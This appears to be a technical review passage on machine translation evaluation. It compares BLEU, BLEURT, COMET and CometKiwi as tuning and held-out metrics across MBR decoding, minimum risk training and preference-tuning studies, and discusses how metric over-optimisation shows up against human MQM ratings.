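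Professional translators marked errors under MQM with the whole document in view. Each major error counted 5, each minor error 1, and each minor punctuation error 0.1. Lower totals are therefore better, unlike in the study by Fernandes and colleagues. The table gives the English–German results, and its first row is a second human translation of the same text. BLEU, chrF, YiSi and BLEURT v0.2 compare each output with one human reference.

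| Output | BLEU | chrF | YiSi | BLEURT v0.2 | MQM errors (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 31.5 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 62.5 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 62.5 | 85.4 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 64.1 | 85.7 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 29.2 | 60.0 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
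| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

The translators found 18 percent fewer errors, weighted by severity, in the translations selected by BLEURT v0.2 than in the beam search output, a statistically significant improvement. BLEU nevertheless fell from 34.3 to 25.4, a larger fall than any in the other study, and chrF and YiSi fell too. Under the usual reading of a held-out metric, these falls would have wrongly indicated that the system had learned to exploit BLEURT.

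The row for the human translation shows that this was not limited to MBR decoding. BLEU, chrF and YiSi all score the human translation below beam search, although raters found about a fifth as many errors in it. BLEURT v0.2 correctly scores the human translation above beam search, but it scores the output it was used to select higher still, although the human translation had less than a quarter as many errors as that output. Selecting by BLEURT v0.2 had therefore inflated its scores considerably, even though quality did improve.

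For German–English, BLEU fell from 33.1 to 28.4 and the error score improved from 0.345 to 0.272, but the paper does not report that improvement as significant. The human translation for this language pair contained critical errors and scored worse than every machine output.

The paper reports scores from two versions of COMET-QE for the English–German outputs, along with a second set of ratings by three professional translators on a scale from 0 to 6. It does not report the reference-based COMET used by Fernandes and colleagues. The mean rating rose from 4.47 for beam search to 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2. The score from the 2020 version of COMET-QE also rose, from 36.0 to 43.4, but the score from the 2021 version fell slightly, from 10.9 to 10.8.

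### Why BLEU fell when the translations improved

BLEU fell because BLEURT selected less predictable wording. The paper gives a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something foreseeable. Beam search translated it literally as "with announcement", while two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue". The translation model gave both human versions a far lower probability than the literal one. If one human version is the reference, BLEU counts only the words "The outbreak" as matching in both the other human version and the mistranslation.

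Freitag and colleagues measured this effect by using BLEU to compare translations with one another. The beam search output scored 77.0 against the MBR output selected by BLEU, so their wording was very similar, but only 39.8 against the output selected by BLEURT v0.2. The two human translations scored about 31 against each other, so competent translators also differ a good deal in wording. Any method that chooses less common wording will tend to lower BLEU, even if the wording is good.

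The gain in quality came from a drop in several kinds of error marked by the raters. Major errors in which a term did not suit the context fell from 151 to 98, mistranslations from 70 to 58, awkward style from 66 to 46, and omissions from 18 to 7. A more fitting word removes an error whether or not the reference uses it.

### Falls that were right

The researchers repeated the BLEURT v0.2 selection with a smaller model of 93 million parameters. BLEU fell from 32.2 to 21.8, not much more than with the large model, but this time the mean human rating also fell, from 4.31 to 3.55.

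| Model | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT v0.2 | Change in human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (375 million parameters) | −8.9 | +7.4 | +0.20 |
| Small (93 million parameters) | −10.4 | +0.8 | −0.76 |

A large fall in BLEU does not always come with lower ratings. It did for the four largest falls in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, but not for the large model here. The better warning was the tuning metric, which barely rose for the small model, though one pair of models is too little evidence for a general rule. Freitag and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding needs a good list of candidates, and the small model's samples were apparently not good enough.

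The Google study also includes a case where held-out BLEURT correctly indicated a problem. When the researchers reranked the large model's 1,000 samples with COMET-QE, some of the selected translations had crucial errors and others were unrelated to the source.

| Output | BLEU | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | Human rating (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Reranked with COMET-QE (2020) | 20.1 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 4.05 |
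| Reranked with COMET-QE (2021) | 15.2 | −12.4 | 63.1 | 3.44 |

(The figure of 39.8 may be a misprint. It puts the first reranked output far below the second, while BLEU, chrF, YiSi, BLEURT v0.1 and the raters all put it above.)

Fernandes and colleagues also got worse translations when they reranked with COMET-QE, but their BLEURT scores rose. The candidates probably explain the difference. Google sampled from the model's whole distribution, which includes very improbable outputs. Fernandes and colleagues limited the large models' samples to the most probable next tokens and took the small models' candidates from beam search, so fewer very improbable translations could become candidates. A translation unrelated to the source is also unrelated to the reference, and BLEURT can detect that even when COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference, does not. The errors in more sensible candidates are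 subtler, and BLEURT seems to have missed them, as COMET-QE did. If this explanation is right, BLEURT works well for catching a QE metric's gross failures but poorly for catching fluent mistranslations.

### A later test of the same selection methods

A larger group, including researchers from both teams, tested MBR again in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) and did not fully reproduce the earlier results. For each language pair, they generated three MBR outputs by selecting from 256 samples with BLEU, BLEURT-20 or the 2020 version of COMET, then collected new MQM ratings. The table shows error scores, so lower is better.

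| Language pair | Selected by BLEU | Selected by COMET | Selected by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| English–Russian | 1.85 | 2.10 | Not listed |
| Chinese–English | 3.00 | 2.87 | 2.51 |

Selection by a learned metric gave better Chinese–English translations than selection by BLEU, but slightly worse German and Russian ones. The German result reverses the order from Google's earlier study. This is surprising because BLEU came last of the 13 reference-based metrics in the same evaluation, while BLEURT-20 was near the top. A metric can be good at ranking ordinary systems and still be poor at selecting outputs, because selection favors translations that the metric overrates. The ratings do not include beam search output from the same models, so they cannot show whether any of the three methods improved on it.

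### Opposite errors

BLEURT and BLEU tended to err in opposite directions as held-out metrics. BLEURT's errors, when COMET or COMET-QE selected the translations, were to rise when the translations got worse, while BLEU's were to fall when they got better, whichever learned metric selected them. BLEURT probably gives high scores to some of the same features as COMET, so it rises when selection favors those features. BLEU gives higher scores to predictable wording, which systems move away from when learned metrics select their translations.

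A result that goes against a metric's usual bias is therefore more informative. BLEU rose in five of the 16 comparisons, and all five had significantly higher human ratings. BLEURT fell in both of Google's COMET-QE experiments, and raters also judged the output worse both times. However, these are only a few cases. All five BLEU gains came from small models trained on little data, whose output had obvious room to improve, and both BLEURT falls involved gross errors.

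The biases also depend on the tuning metric. When Google selected translations by BLEU, held-out BLEURT v0.2 fell from 71.6 to 70.5, although the raters found somewhat fewer errors. BLEURT may therefore also have wrongly indicated a drop in quality, but the reduction in errors was not significant.

Developers who tune a strong model on a learned metric will often see BLEURT rise and BLEU fall. That combination occurred in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Human ratings rose in six of those 11 and fell in the other five.

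## Optimising BLEURT and COMET to expose their errors

Freitag, Fernandes and their colleagues selected translations by a metric to improve translation quality. Other researchers have optimised metrics to find bad translations that get high scores. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained models on one metric at a time and tracked how the other metrics' scores changed. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, selected translations by COMET and checked them for particular mistakes.

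### Training on one metric at a time

Yan and colleagues first trained small translation models in the ordinary way, on 1.3 to 4.3 million sentence pairs per language pair. Each model translated German, Chinese or Finnish to or from English. They then continued with minimum risk training, which makes translations with high metric scores more probable. They optimised one metric per run, using 12 candidate translations per sentence from beam search.

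The study used BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, BARTScore and UniTE. BARTScore rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. UniTE is a learned metric that can compare a translation with the source, the reference or both. The table shows how much each score had changed on English–German when the tuning metric peaked.

| Tuning metric | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE (reference only) |
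|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | −100.00% | −107.48% | +14.96% | −435.00% | −423.12% |
| BARTScore | −100.00% | −176.84% | −79.78% | −574.39% | −397.07% |
| COMET | −14.79% | −3.01% | +1.65% | +13.38% | +10.86% |
| UniTE (reference only) | −31.69% | −11.51% | −0.37% | +2.66% | +19.11% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the score went from positive to negative. The percentages cannot be compared across metrics, because each metric has a different scale and zero point.

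### The same hotel review for every sentence

The model tuned on BLEURT had stopped translating and tended to produce a clumsy German hotel review, whatever the source sentence. The review praised the location and the staff and contained the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Two versions of it, differing only in a capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 outputs on the test set.

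Yan and colleagues call such sentences universal translations because BLEURT gives them high scores against any reference. They scored one version against three unrelated references and got 0.8693 for "123", 0.8970 for "a" and 0.8341 for an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. LILT's tuned model, by comparison, averaged 0.7790 for real translations.

The researchers trace the reviews to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similarly worded hotel reviews, so the model could already produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT's high scores reinforced this tendency. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data, a mix of translation corpora and artificial examples, also contributed. This is less certain because the paper describes the artificial examples used for the original BLEURT, but the researchers ran BLEURT-20, which Google trained on different ones.

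A held-out metric works very well in a case like this. The flaw was specific to BLEURT, and the failure was so severe that scores on BLEU, BERTScore, COMET and UniTE all collapsed. Any one of them would have alerted a developer. BLEURT also exposed the problem when the researchers tuned on BARTScore, which led the German–English model to repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. BLEURT scores fell in all six language directions in those runs, by 45 to 80 percent in five of them.

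The BLEURT-tuned model also improved before it collapsed. Early in training, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE all rose, although BLEU and BERTScore fell. BLEURT did not peak until step 5,750, after the collapse, whereas COMET peaked at step 550 in the run tuned on COMET. The researchers kept the version with the highest BLEURT score, so they kept a collapsed one. A developer who chose the version by COMET would have stopped much earlier.

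BLEURT's flaw appeared only in translation out of English. English–Chinese collapsed much as English–German did, with BLEURT up 28.97 percent and BLEU down 96.77 percent. English–Finnish degraded less, with BLEU falling by half and COMET by 8 percent. In all three directions into English, tuning on BLEURT raised COMET and UniTE and lowered BLEU by at most 7 percent.

### Tuning on COMET

Tuning on COMET caused no such collapse. On English–German, UniTE rose by 10.86 percent and BLEURT by 1.65 percent, while BLEU fell by 14.79 percent. BLEURT rose and BLEU fell in all six translation directions.

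Yan and colleagues suggest that the models moved towards translations close to the reference in meaning but different in wording, and that COMET and UniTE may be more robust than BLEURT. This is plausible, but the study has no human ratings to confirm it. When Fernandes and colleagues selected translations by COMET or COMET-QE and BLEURT rose while BLEU fell, the translations were better about as often as they were worse. The BLEURT gains from COMET tuning were also small. If the English–German model started from a score of about 0.7, a rise of 1.65 percent is about 0.012. Gains of that size did not reliably indicate better translations in Fernandes and colleagues' study.

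The researchers warn against overinterpreting agreement between metrics, because their method detects a metric's flaw only when another metric does not share it.

*Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang, 2023) reports that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET all penalised altered translations more heavily than human judges did. The study altered the translations by substituting words or by having a language model fill in blanked-out ones, and looked for cases where the scores dropped too far. If a developer tuned on COMET and checked with BLEURT, both metrics could therefore over-penalise wording that people find only slightly worse.

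### Which metrics move together

Across the training runs for translation into English, the most strongly correlated pairs of metrics were COMET with UniTE and BLEURT with BERTScore. Yan and colleagues conclude that metrics built on the same pre-trained model score translations by similar criteria. COMET and UniTE are built on XLM-R, and they list BLEURT and BERTScore as built on BERT.

A shared pre-trained model is a doubtful explanation for the correlation between BLEURT and BERTScore, because BLEURT-20, the version the researchers ran, is built on RemBERT, which BERTScore did not use. Both metrics also compare the translation only with the reference and ignore the source, which could explain their correlation just as well. The evidence from COMET and UniTE is better because they share XLM-R, but both are also trained on human ratings, and the study did not vary one factor while holding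 the other constant.

The results still suggest that BLEURT is a more independent check on COMET than UniTE is. The researchers tuned models on two forms of UniTE in six translation directions each, for a total of 12 runs. COMET rose in nine of these runs, while BLEURT rose in only three and usually fell slightly. Without human ratings, there is no way to tell which metric was right.

### Two ways to prevent the collapse

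Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English–German model. One combines the minimum-risk loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each token of the reference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the metrics that use no human ratings held steady and the learned metrics rose. A hotel review has few tokens in common with most references, so the second term penalises it.

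The other repair tunes on two metrics at once. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, and the combination with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 percent, more than tuning on COMET alone. (Kovacs and colleagues later combined metrics during decoding.)

To check that the repetition had gone, the researchers measured the entropy of the outputs,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

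where $p_i$ is the share of outputs that consist of sentence $i$. The model tuned on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, about what 96 equally common sentences would give. Both combinations reached 11.55, the same as the human references. Since $\log_2 3003$ is 11.55, that is the highest value possible and means that practically every output was different. It does not mean that the translations were good, because any 3,003 different sentences would get the same figure.

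A developer who tunes on both BLEURT and COMET can no longer use either as a held-out metric. UniTE is a weak substitute because its scores correlate so closely with COMET's.

### COMET and wrong numbers

Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET gives high scores to fluent translations with a wrong number or name. Such errors are harder to spot than a model's use of a hotel review as the translation of every sentence.

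They trained two models, one for each direction between English and German, and drew 100 samples for each sentence of the WMT 2021 test set. They used MBR decoding to choose among the samples, with COMET, BLEU or chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) as the metric. In one example a musician left his band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gave the year as 1980. Such errors occurred even when most of the samples, which also served as the references, had the right number.

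To measure the problem, the researchers compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and extra numbers. The score also counts some harmless differences as mistakes, such as "15" written as "fifteen", so they checked the mismatches in the MBR outputs by hand to find the real errors.

| Output | Number match, German–English | Number match, English–German | Genuine number errors |
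|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | Not reported |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 4.4% |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET (2020, DA) | 90.34 | 89.14 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET (2021, MQM) | 82.35 | 77.10 | 16.6% |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.65 | 90.17 | Not reported |

The COMET version trained on MQM ratings led to more than twice as many number errors as the one trained on DA ratings, although MQM is the more careful form of human evaluation. COMET was also weak on names. In English–German, the match with the names in the reference was 70.03 for beam search, about 62 for MBR with either lexical metric, and about 54 for MBR with either version of COMET.

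MBR decoding might have caused some of these errors, since it compares rough samples with one another. The researchers therefore also planted errors in good translations and scored the altered translations against two human references, which is closer to how developers normally use COMET. Changing a number lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.068 on average and changing a person's name by 0.123, but changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.360. Replacing one digit in a German translation lowered the score by only 0.019. BLEU, by contrast, penalised wrong numbers and names more than wrong nouns.

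Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They added about 61,000 examples with planted number and name errors to the original 640,000 and lowered the human ratings of the added examples, by 0.8 standard deviations in the strongest version. The retrained metric ranked whole systems about as well as before and penalised wrong numbers and names much more, but it still penalised a substituted digit less than a misspelt noun. When they used it for MBR decoding, numbers and names in the translations matched better than before, but not as well as with the better lexical metric in either direction.

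The researchers suspect that XLM-R is the cause. It may represent different numbers, and different rare names, in very similar ways, which would make them hard to separate through fine-tuning. If they are right, other metrics built on XLM-R probably have the same weakness, and using one of them as the held-out metric would not reveal it. BLEURT-20 uses a different language model, but the experiments covered only COMET, so they do not show whether BLEURT does better.

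### Testing one kind of error at a time

An average score on a second metric can easily miss such errors. If one translation in 20 has a wrong number, and each error lowers that translation's score by 0.068, as in the test of COMET, the average for the whole test set falls by only 0.0034. In the German experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 0.0564, so improvements elsewhere would far outweigh the loss. Even if a metric penalised wrong numbers several times more heavily, the average could still rise.

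Targeted tests avoid this by giving the metric two translations, one of which contains a known error, and counting how often it scores the correct one higher. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) contains 36,476 such pairs, covering 68 kinds of error and 146 language pairs. Its tests of numbers and names have three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the wrong translation is a copy of the good one with one detail changed. At the hardest, the good translation is a free paraphrase, while the wrong one copies the reference word for word except for an error such as "Garza" in place of "Madonna". A metric that relies on similar wording will score the copy with the wrong name higher.

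The scores run from −1, when the metric always rates the wrong translation higher, to 1, when it always rates the right one higher. A score of 0 means the metric is right half the time.

| Type of error | BLEU | BLEURT-20 | COMET-22 | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (includes wrong numbers, names, dates and units) | −0.420 | 0.142 | 0.461 | 0.493 |
| Word too specific | −0.838 | 0.200 | 0.690 | 0.738 |
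| Word too general | −0.856 | 0.014 | 0.538 | 0.574 |
| Text left untranslated | 0.353 | 0.748 | 0.536 | 0.230 |
| Wrong language | 0.661 | 0.533 | −0.318 | −0.359 |

BLEURT-20 preferred the right translation in about 57 percent of the hallucination tests, compared with about 75 percent for CometKiwi. Because BLEURT-20 misses more of these errors than CometKiwi does, it is a poor check on CometKiwi for hallucinations. The 2020 version of COMET scored 0.016, almost no better than chance, which agrees with Amrhein and Sennrich's findings.

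BLEURT-20 did much better than CometKiwi on untranslated text and on translations into the wrong language. The wrong-language test is especially hard for a metric without a reference, because it compares a human translation into a related language with a machine translation into the right one. A repeat of the tests in *ACES* (2023) again put BLEURT-20 far ahead of CometKiwi on both. BLEURT was therefore well suited to catching copied text or the wrong language when LILT's researchers used it to check their CometKiwi-tuned model, but much less suited to catching a wrong figure or a word that was slightly too specific.

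Models do learn to exploit such gaps. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used MetricX-24 without references as the reward for reinforcement learning, and in some language directions the model ended up repeating the source sentence. The paper also shows an English sentence translated into Korean instead of Chinese. xCOMET gave this translation 97.90 out of 100, and MetricX gave it −2.36 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. To address these problems, the paper gives any output in the wrong language the lowest possible reward and adds a separate score for how well the words of the translation match those of the source.

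### Whether newer metrics do better

Developers of newer metrics have tested for some of these weaknesses. *xCOMET* (2023) reports that planted negation errors, wrong numbers and wrong names lowered the metric's score by a median of around 20 points, and that the metric marked most of them as critical. This is a clear advance on the COMET versions that Amrhein and Sennrich examined. However, recognising a planted error is easier than choosing among many flawed candidates. In WMT's 2021 tests, COMET usually scored a correct translation above a copy with the numbers swapped, yet MBR decoding with COMET still selected many wrong numbers.

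Juraska and colleagues added artificial bad translations to MetricX-24's training data to cover types of error that are rare in the WMT ratings, and built a test set of the same types. The added translations did not prevent the failures that Liu and colleagues found when they tuned on MetricX-24.

BLEURT-20 is a fixed release from 2021, so it has not benefited from this later work. It still detects some errors well. *DEMETR* (2022) tests metrics on one kind of error at a time. When the error was a word in the wrong part of speech, BLEURT-20 scored the correct translation higher in 96.6 percent of cases, about the same as COMET and well above BLEU's 63.3 percent. Negation is harder for it. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) presents NegBLEURT, a variant that is much more sensitive than BLEURT-20 to negations and antonyms that reverse the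 meaning, though still less sensitive to them than to other errors. A developer who keeps BLEURT-20 as the held-out metric can cover some of its gaps with simple programs that compare the numbers in the source and the translation, as Amrhein and Sennrich did, or identify the language of the output.

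## Preference tuning on CometKiwi with BLEURT as the check

Developers usually stop tuning a model while its scores still look plausible, before its output becomes obviously wrong. It is then much harder to tell whether the translations have improved. Uhlig and colleagues at LILT tuned a model on CometKiwi under these conditions, checked it with COMET-22, BLEURT and BLEU, and had professional translators count the errors in two of its languages.

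### How Direct Quality Optimization works

Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) repeats direct preference optimisation (DPO) in rounds, with CometKiwi ranking the translations. The researchers started from Megatron, an NVIDIA model with 500 million parameters that translates English into 30 languages, and tuned it on five of them: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Each round has four steps.

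1. The researchers draw 8,000 English sentences and assign each to one of the five languages at random.
2. The current model samples 64 translations of each sentence and adds its greedy translation, for a total of 520,000.
3. CometKiwi scores them all. The translation with the highest score becomes the preferred one, and the rejected one is a random pick from those that score more than 0.005 lower.
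4. The model trains on the resulting pairs, slightly under 8,000 of them, for eight passes.

The next round uses new sentences and new translations from the updated model. The researchers ran five rounds and needed no human translations.

Several of these choices should limit over-optimisation. The margin of 0.005 drops pairs whose difference may be noise. The model samples only from its more probable next tokens, so few implausible translations become candidates. DPO keeps the original model as its frozen reference through all five rounds, which discourages the tuned model from drifting far from it. The finished model also translates without CometKiwi, which helps because a metric distorts scores more when it picks the final outputs than when it only filters training data. However, the best-scoring of 65 candidates is often one that CometKiwi overrates, and each new round starts from a model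 that has already learned from such choices.

### Gains on four metrics

The table shows average scores on the FLORES+ test set before and after tuning, and the gains for each group of languages. The 14 related languages belong to the same families as the tuned ones, and the other 11 do not.

| Metric | Before | After | Gain, 5 tuned languages | Gain, 14 related languages | Gain, 11 unrelated languages |
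|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (tuning metric) | 0.8387 | 0.8508 | 0.0129 | 0.0110 | 0.0129 |
| COMET-22 | 0.8741 | 0.8873 | 0.0142 | 0.0116 | 0.0147 |
| BLEURT | 0.7614 | 0.7790 | 0.0150 | 0.0165 | 0.0202 |
| BLEU | 34.19 | 35.31 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 1.29 |

All three learned metrics rose in all 30 languages, on both FLORES+ and NTREX, a test set of news text. On NTREX, the average BLEURT score rose from 0.7016 to 0.7212.

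Uhlig and colleagues cite COMET-22 and BLEURT as their checks for reward hacking. BLEURT is the more independent of the two. COMET-22 is a weak check because it is closely related to CometKiwi. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) describes both CometKiwi and the DA version of COMET as trained on WMT's direct assessment scores.

The rise in BLEU may be the best automatic evidence of the three, because BLEU usually falls when developers select translations with a learned metric. The few BLEU gains in Fernandes and colleagues' study all came with better human ratings, but they occurred only in small models with obvious errors to fix. Megatron is also a fairly small model, and in the human evaluation below it made about one major error per sentence.

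BLEU fell only in Hindi, by 0.4 on each test set. Of the five tuned languages, Hindi also had the largest CometKiwi gain on NTREX, at 0.0237. Over-optimisation would be expected to produce this pattern, but it also occurs when a model produces good translations worded differently from the reference. The drop in BLEU is small, and nobody rated the Hindi translations.

### Languages left out of tuning

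CometKiwi scored no Finnish or Korean translations during tuning, so the model could not have learned CometKiwi's errors specific to those languages. Scores in those languages rose anyway, and the average BLEURT gain was largest in the languages least related to the tuned ones. The gains are therefore unlikely to come mainly from CometKiwi's errors in individual languages. They could still come from an error common to all languages. For instance, if CometKiwi and BLEURT both overrate literal wording, a model could learn from German and Chinese examples to translate more literally, and do the same in Finnish.

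Uhlig and colleagues also found an improvement that does not depend on any metric. Latvian adapts foreign names to its own spelling and grammar, so George Clooney becomes "Džordžs Klūnijs". The tuned model almost always did this, while the original model did it only occasionally. It cannot have learned this from the tuning data, which contained no language close to Latvian. They suggest that the model had already learned both ways of writing names from web text of mixed quality, and that tuning made it favour whatever is more common in better translations.

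They interpret another result similarly, but less convincingly. After they applied DQO to a larger English–German model, its perplexity on its own training data rose from 7.219 to 9.435, meaning that it predicted that data less well. They take this as evidence that the training data differs from what people want, since much of it consists of misaligned sentences, machine translations and stilted human translations. But a model that had learned to exploit CometKiwi would also move away from its training data, and the gains they cite for this model are on CometKiwi and COMET.

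### What the translators found

For the human evaluation, Uhlig and colleagues chose Japanese and Lithuanian, which are not closely related to the tuned languages and were not outliers in their metric gains. Professional translators marked errors in 100 segments per language, drawn from FLORES+ as whole documents of two to five sentences. A major error counted as 5 and a minor one as 1, as in Google's MBR study, but a segment that did not translate the source at all counted as 25. The table gives the average number of errors per segment.

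| | Japanese, before | Japanese, after | Lithuanian, before | Lithuanian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a translation | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Other major errors | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minor errors | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Minor punctuation errors | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Weighted score (lower is better) | 6.256 | 5.223 | 6.402 | 5.030 |

(The Japanese counts do not quite add up to the weighted scores. They give 6.366 and 5.283, which makes no difference to the result.)

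The weighted score fell by 17 percent in Japanese and 21 percent in Lithuanian, and both improvements are statistically significant (p = 0.012 and p = 0.001). There were fewer general errors, such as omissions and mistranslations, and fewer language-specific errors, such as those in grammar and register. The translators' judgments therefore confirm the direction of the BLEURT gain in these two languages.

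They do not confirm its size, because no fixed rate converts BLEURT points into errors. In Japanese, BLEURT rose by 0.0149 on the full test set, a smaller gain than for Fernandes and colleagues' reranked Russian translations, which got worse. Two languages are also too few to show whether a larger BLEURT gain means a larger improvement. With 100 segments, a few bad ones can greatly affect the result. In Lithuanian, the number of segments that were not translations at all fell from three to one, and those two segments account for more than a third of the improvement.

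The larger gap is that nobody rated translations into any of the five tuned languages. The researchers chose Japanese and Lithuanian to study how improvements carry over to unrelated languages, which makes sense for that purpose. The choice is less useful as a test for reward hacking, because CometKiwi most directly influenced Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Ratings of the Hindi output would have been especially informative, because BLEURT and BLEU disagree there.

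### ALMA-R

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used the same check on a much larger model in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They tuned ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained for translation, and called the result ALMA-R. Their preference data covers translation between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, in both directions. For each of 2,009 sentences per language pair, they collected three translations, one by ALMA, one by GPT-4 and the human reference. They scored all three with two QE metrics of about 10 billion parameters each, the 2023 version of CometKiwi (KIWI-XXL) and xCOMET used without a reference. The translation with the highest average score was labeled preferred and the one with the lowest was labeled rejected. Adding about a thousand pairs ranked by people had little effect.

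Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) drops DPO's frozen copy of the model, which saves memory and time, and adds a term that rewards the model for producing the preferred translation:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_w}{p_l}\right) - \log p_w$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected translation.

The main results use three metrics from the COMET family, two of which were also used to choose the training pairs. Scores on the other metrics are in the appendices. The table shows averages over five language pairs in each direction on the WMT 2021 and 2022 test sets.

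| Metric | Chose the training pairs | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | Yes | 81.50 → 82.43 | 82.66 → 85.74 |
| xCOMET | Yes | 86.74 → 89.11 | 92.76 → 94.05 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 80.53 → 81.33 | 82.48 → 83.34 |
| COMET-22 | No | 84.59 → 85.21 | 87.00 → 87.74 |
| BLEURT-20 | No | 73.96 → 74.79 | 75.02 → 76.04 |
| BLEU | No | 35.82 → 35.45 | 31.87 → 27.03 |

Xu and colleagues ask whether their translations are better or just closer to what the metrics score highly. They first rebuilt the training data with only one of the two metrics and found that scores on the other rose nearly as much. Because both metrics belong to the COMET family, they then scored the translations with BLEURT-20, and those scores rose in all ten translation directions. *CRPO* (2025), a later preference-tuning method for ALMA and other models, also uses BLEURT-20 because its reward comes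 from COMET metrics, which have similar training procedures.

ALMA-R's BLEURT gains average 0.0083 for translation into English and 0.0102 for translation out of English, on the scale from 0 to 1. These gains are smaller than LILT's and about the same size as those that came with lower human ratings in Fernandes and colleagues' study.

The researchers also argue that a model cannot easily raise these metrics without improving. When they trained ALMA on the same data with plain DPO, or by imitating the preferred translations, its KIWI-XXL and xCOMET scores fell slightly for translation out of English. They reason that if two other methods could not exploit the metrics' biases, CPO probably did not either. This does not follow, because a method that optimises poorly can also fail to raise a score. Imitation did raise both scores for translation into English, and they also report that DPO improved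 considerably once they added CPO's second term to it.

The human ratings are stronger evidence. Four bilingual speakers each scored 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had produced each translation. The mean score was 4.86 for ALMA and 5.16 for ALMA-R. ALMA-R's translation was better in 37.5 percent of the pairs and worse in 22.2 percent, and the rest were ties. The ratings agree with BLEURT rather than BLEU, which had fallen from 25.46 to 23.23 for Chinese–English.

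Chinese–English also had the largest BLEURT gain of the ten directions, at 0.0211, and it does not represent translation out of English, where BLEU fell by almost five points on average. Xu and colleagues, in a passage headed "Stop Using BLEU", attribute the drop to the variety of good translations that advanced models produce. They may well be right, but nobody rated translations in the five directions where the metrics disagreed most.

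The paper also lists how large a difference on each metric must be to agree with human judgement a given share of the time, using estimates by Kocmi and colleagues. By that list, ALMA-R's gain of 2.82 on KIWI-XXL for English–Czech should match human judgement in more than 90 percent of cases, and its BLEU loss of 6.06 in the same translation direction should match in more than 85 percent. Both estimates cannot hold for this model, because one metric rates it better and the other rates it worse. A metric's agreement with people on ordinary pairs of systems is a poor guide to its reliability once a developer has tuned one of the systems on that metric.

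### Tuning on one metric at a time

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), a group that included COMET developers, examined the disagreement more closely in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* They repeated the ALMA-R training with one tuning metric per run and varied the source of the candidate translations. The table shows results for translation out of English on the WMT 2022 test set. "Three sources" means ALMA, GPT-4 and the human reference.

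| Tuning metric | Candidates | xCOMET | CometKiwi (2023) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| xCOMET | Three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CometKiwi | Three sources | 92.19 | 83.64 | 48.11 |
| xCOMET | ALMA and GPT-4 | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| xCOMET | ALMA only, best settings | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |
| chrF | Three sources | 88.89 | 80.99 | 42.50 |
| chrF | ALMA and GPT-4 | 90.83 | 79.37 | 51.11 |

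Tuning on xCOMET raised the held-out CometKiwi score by 2.43 points, and tuning on CometKiwi itself raised it by 2.47. A held-out metric that rises nearly as much as it would under direct tuning provides almost no check. The researchers suspect that the two metrics correlate so closely because they were trained on similar data. When Fernandes and colleagues selected German translations with COMET, BLEURT rose less than half as much as it did when they selected with BLEURT.

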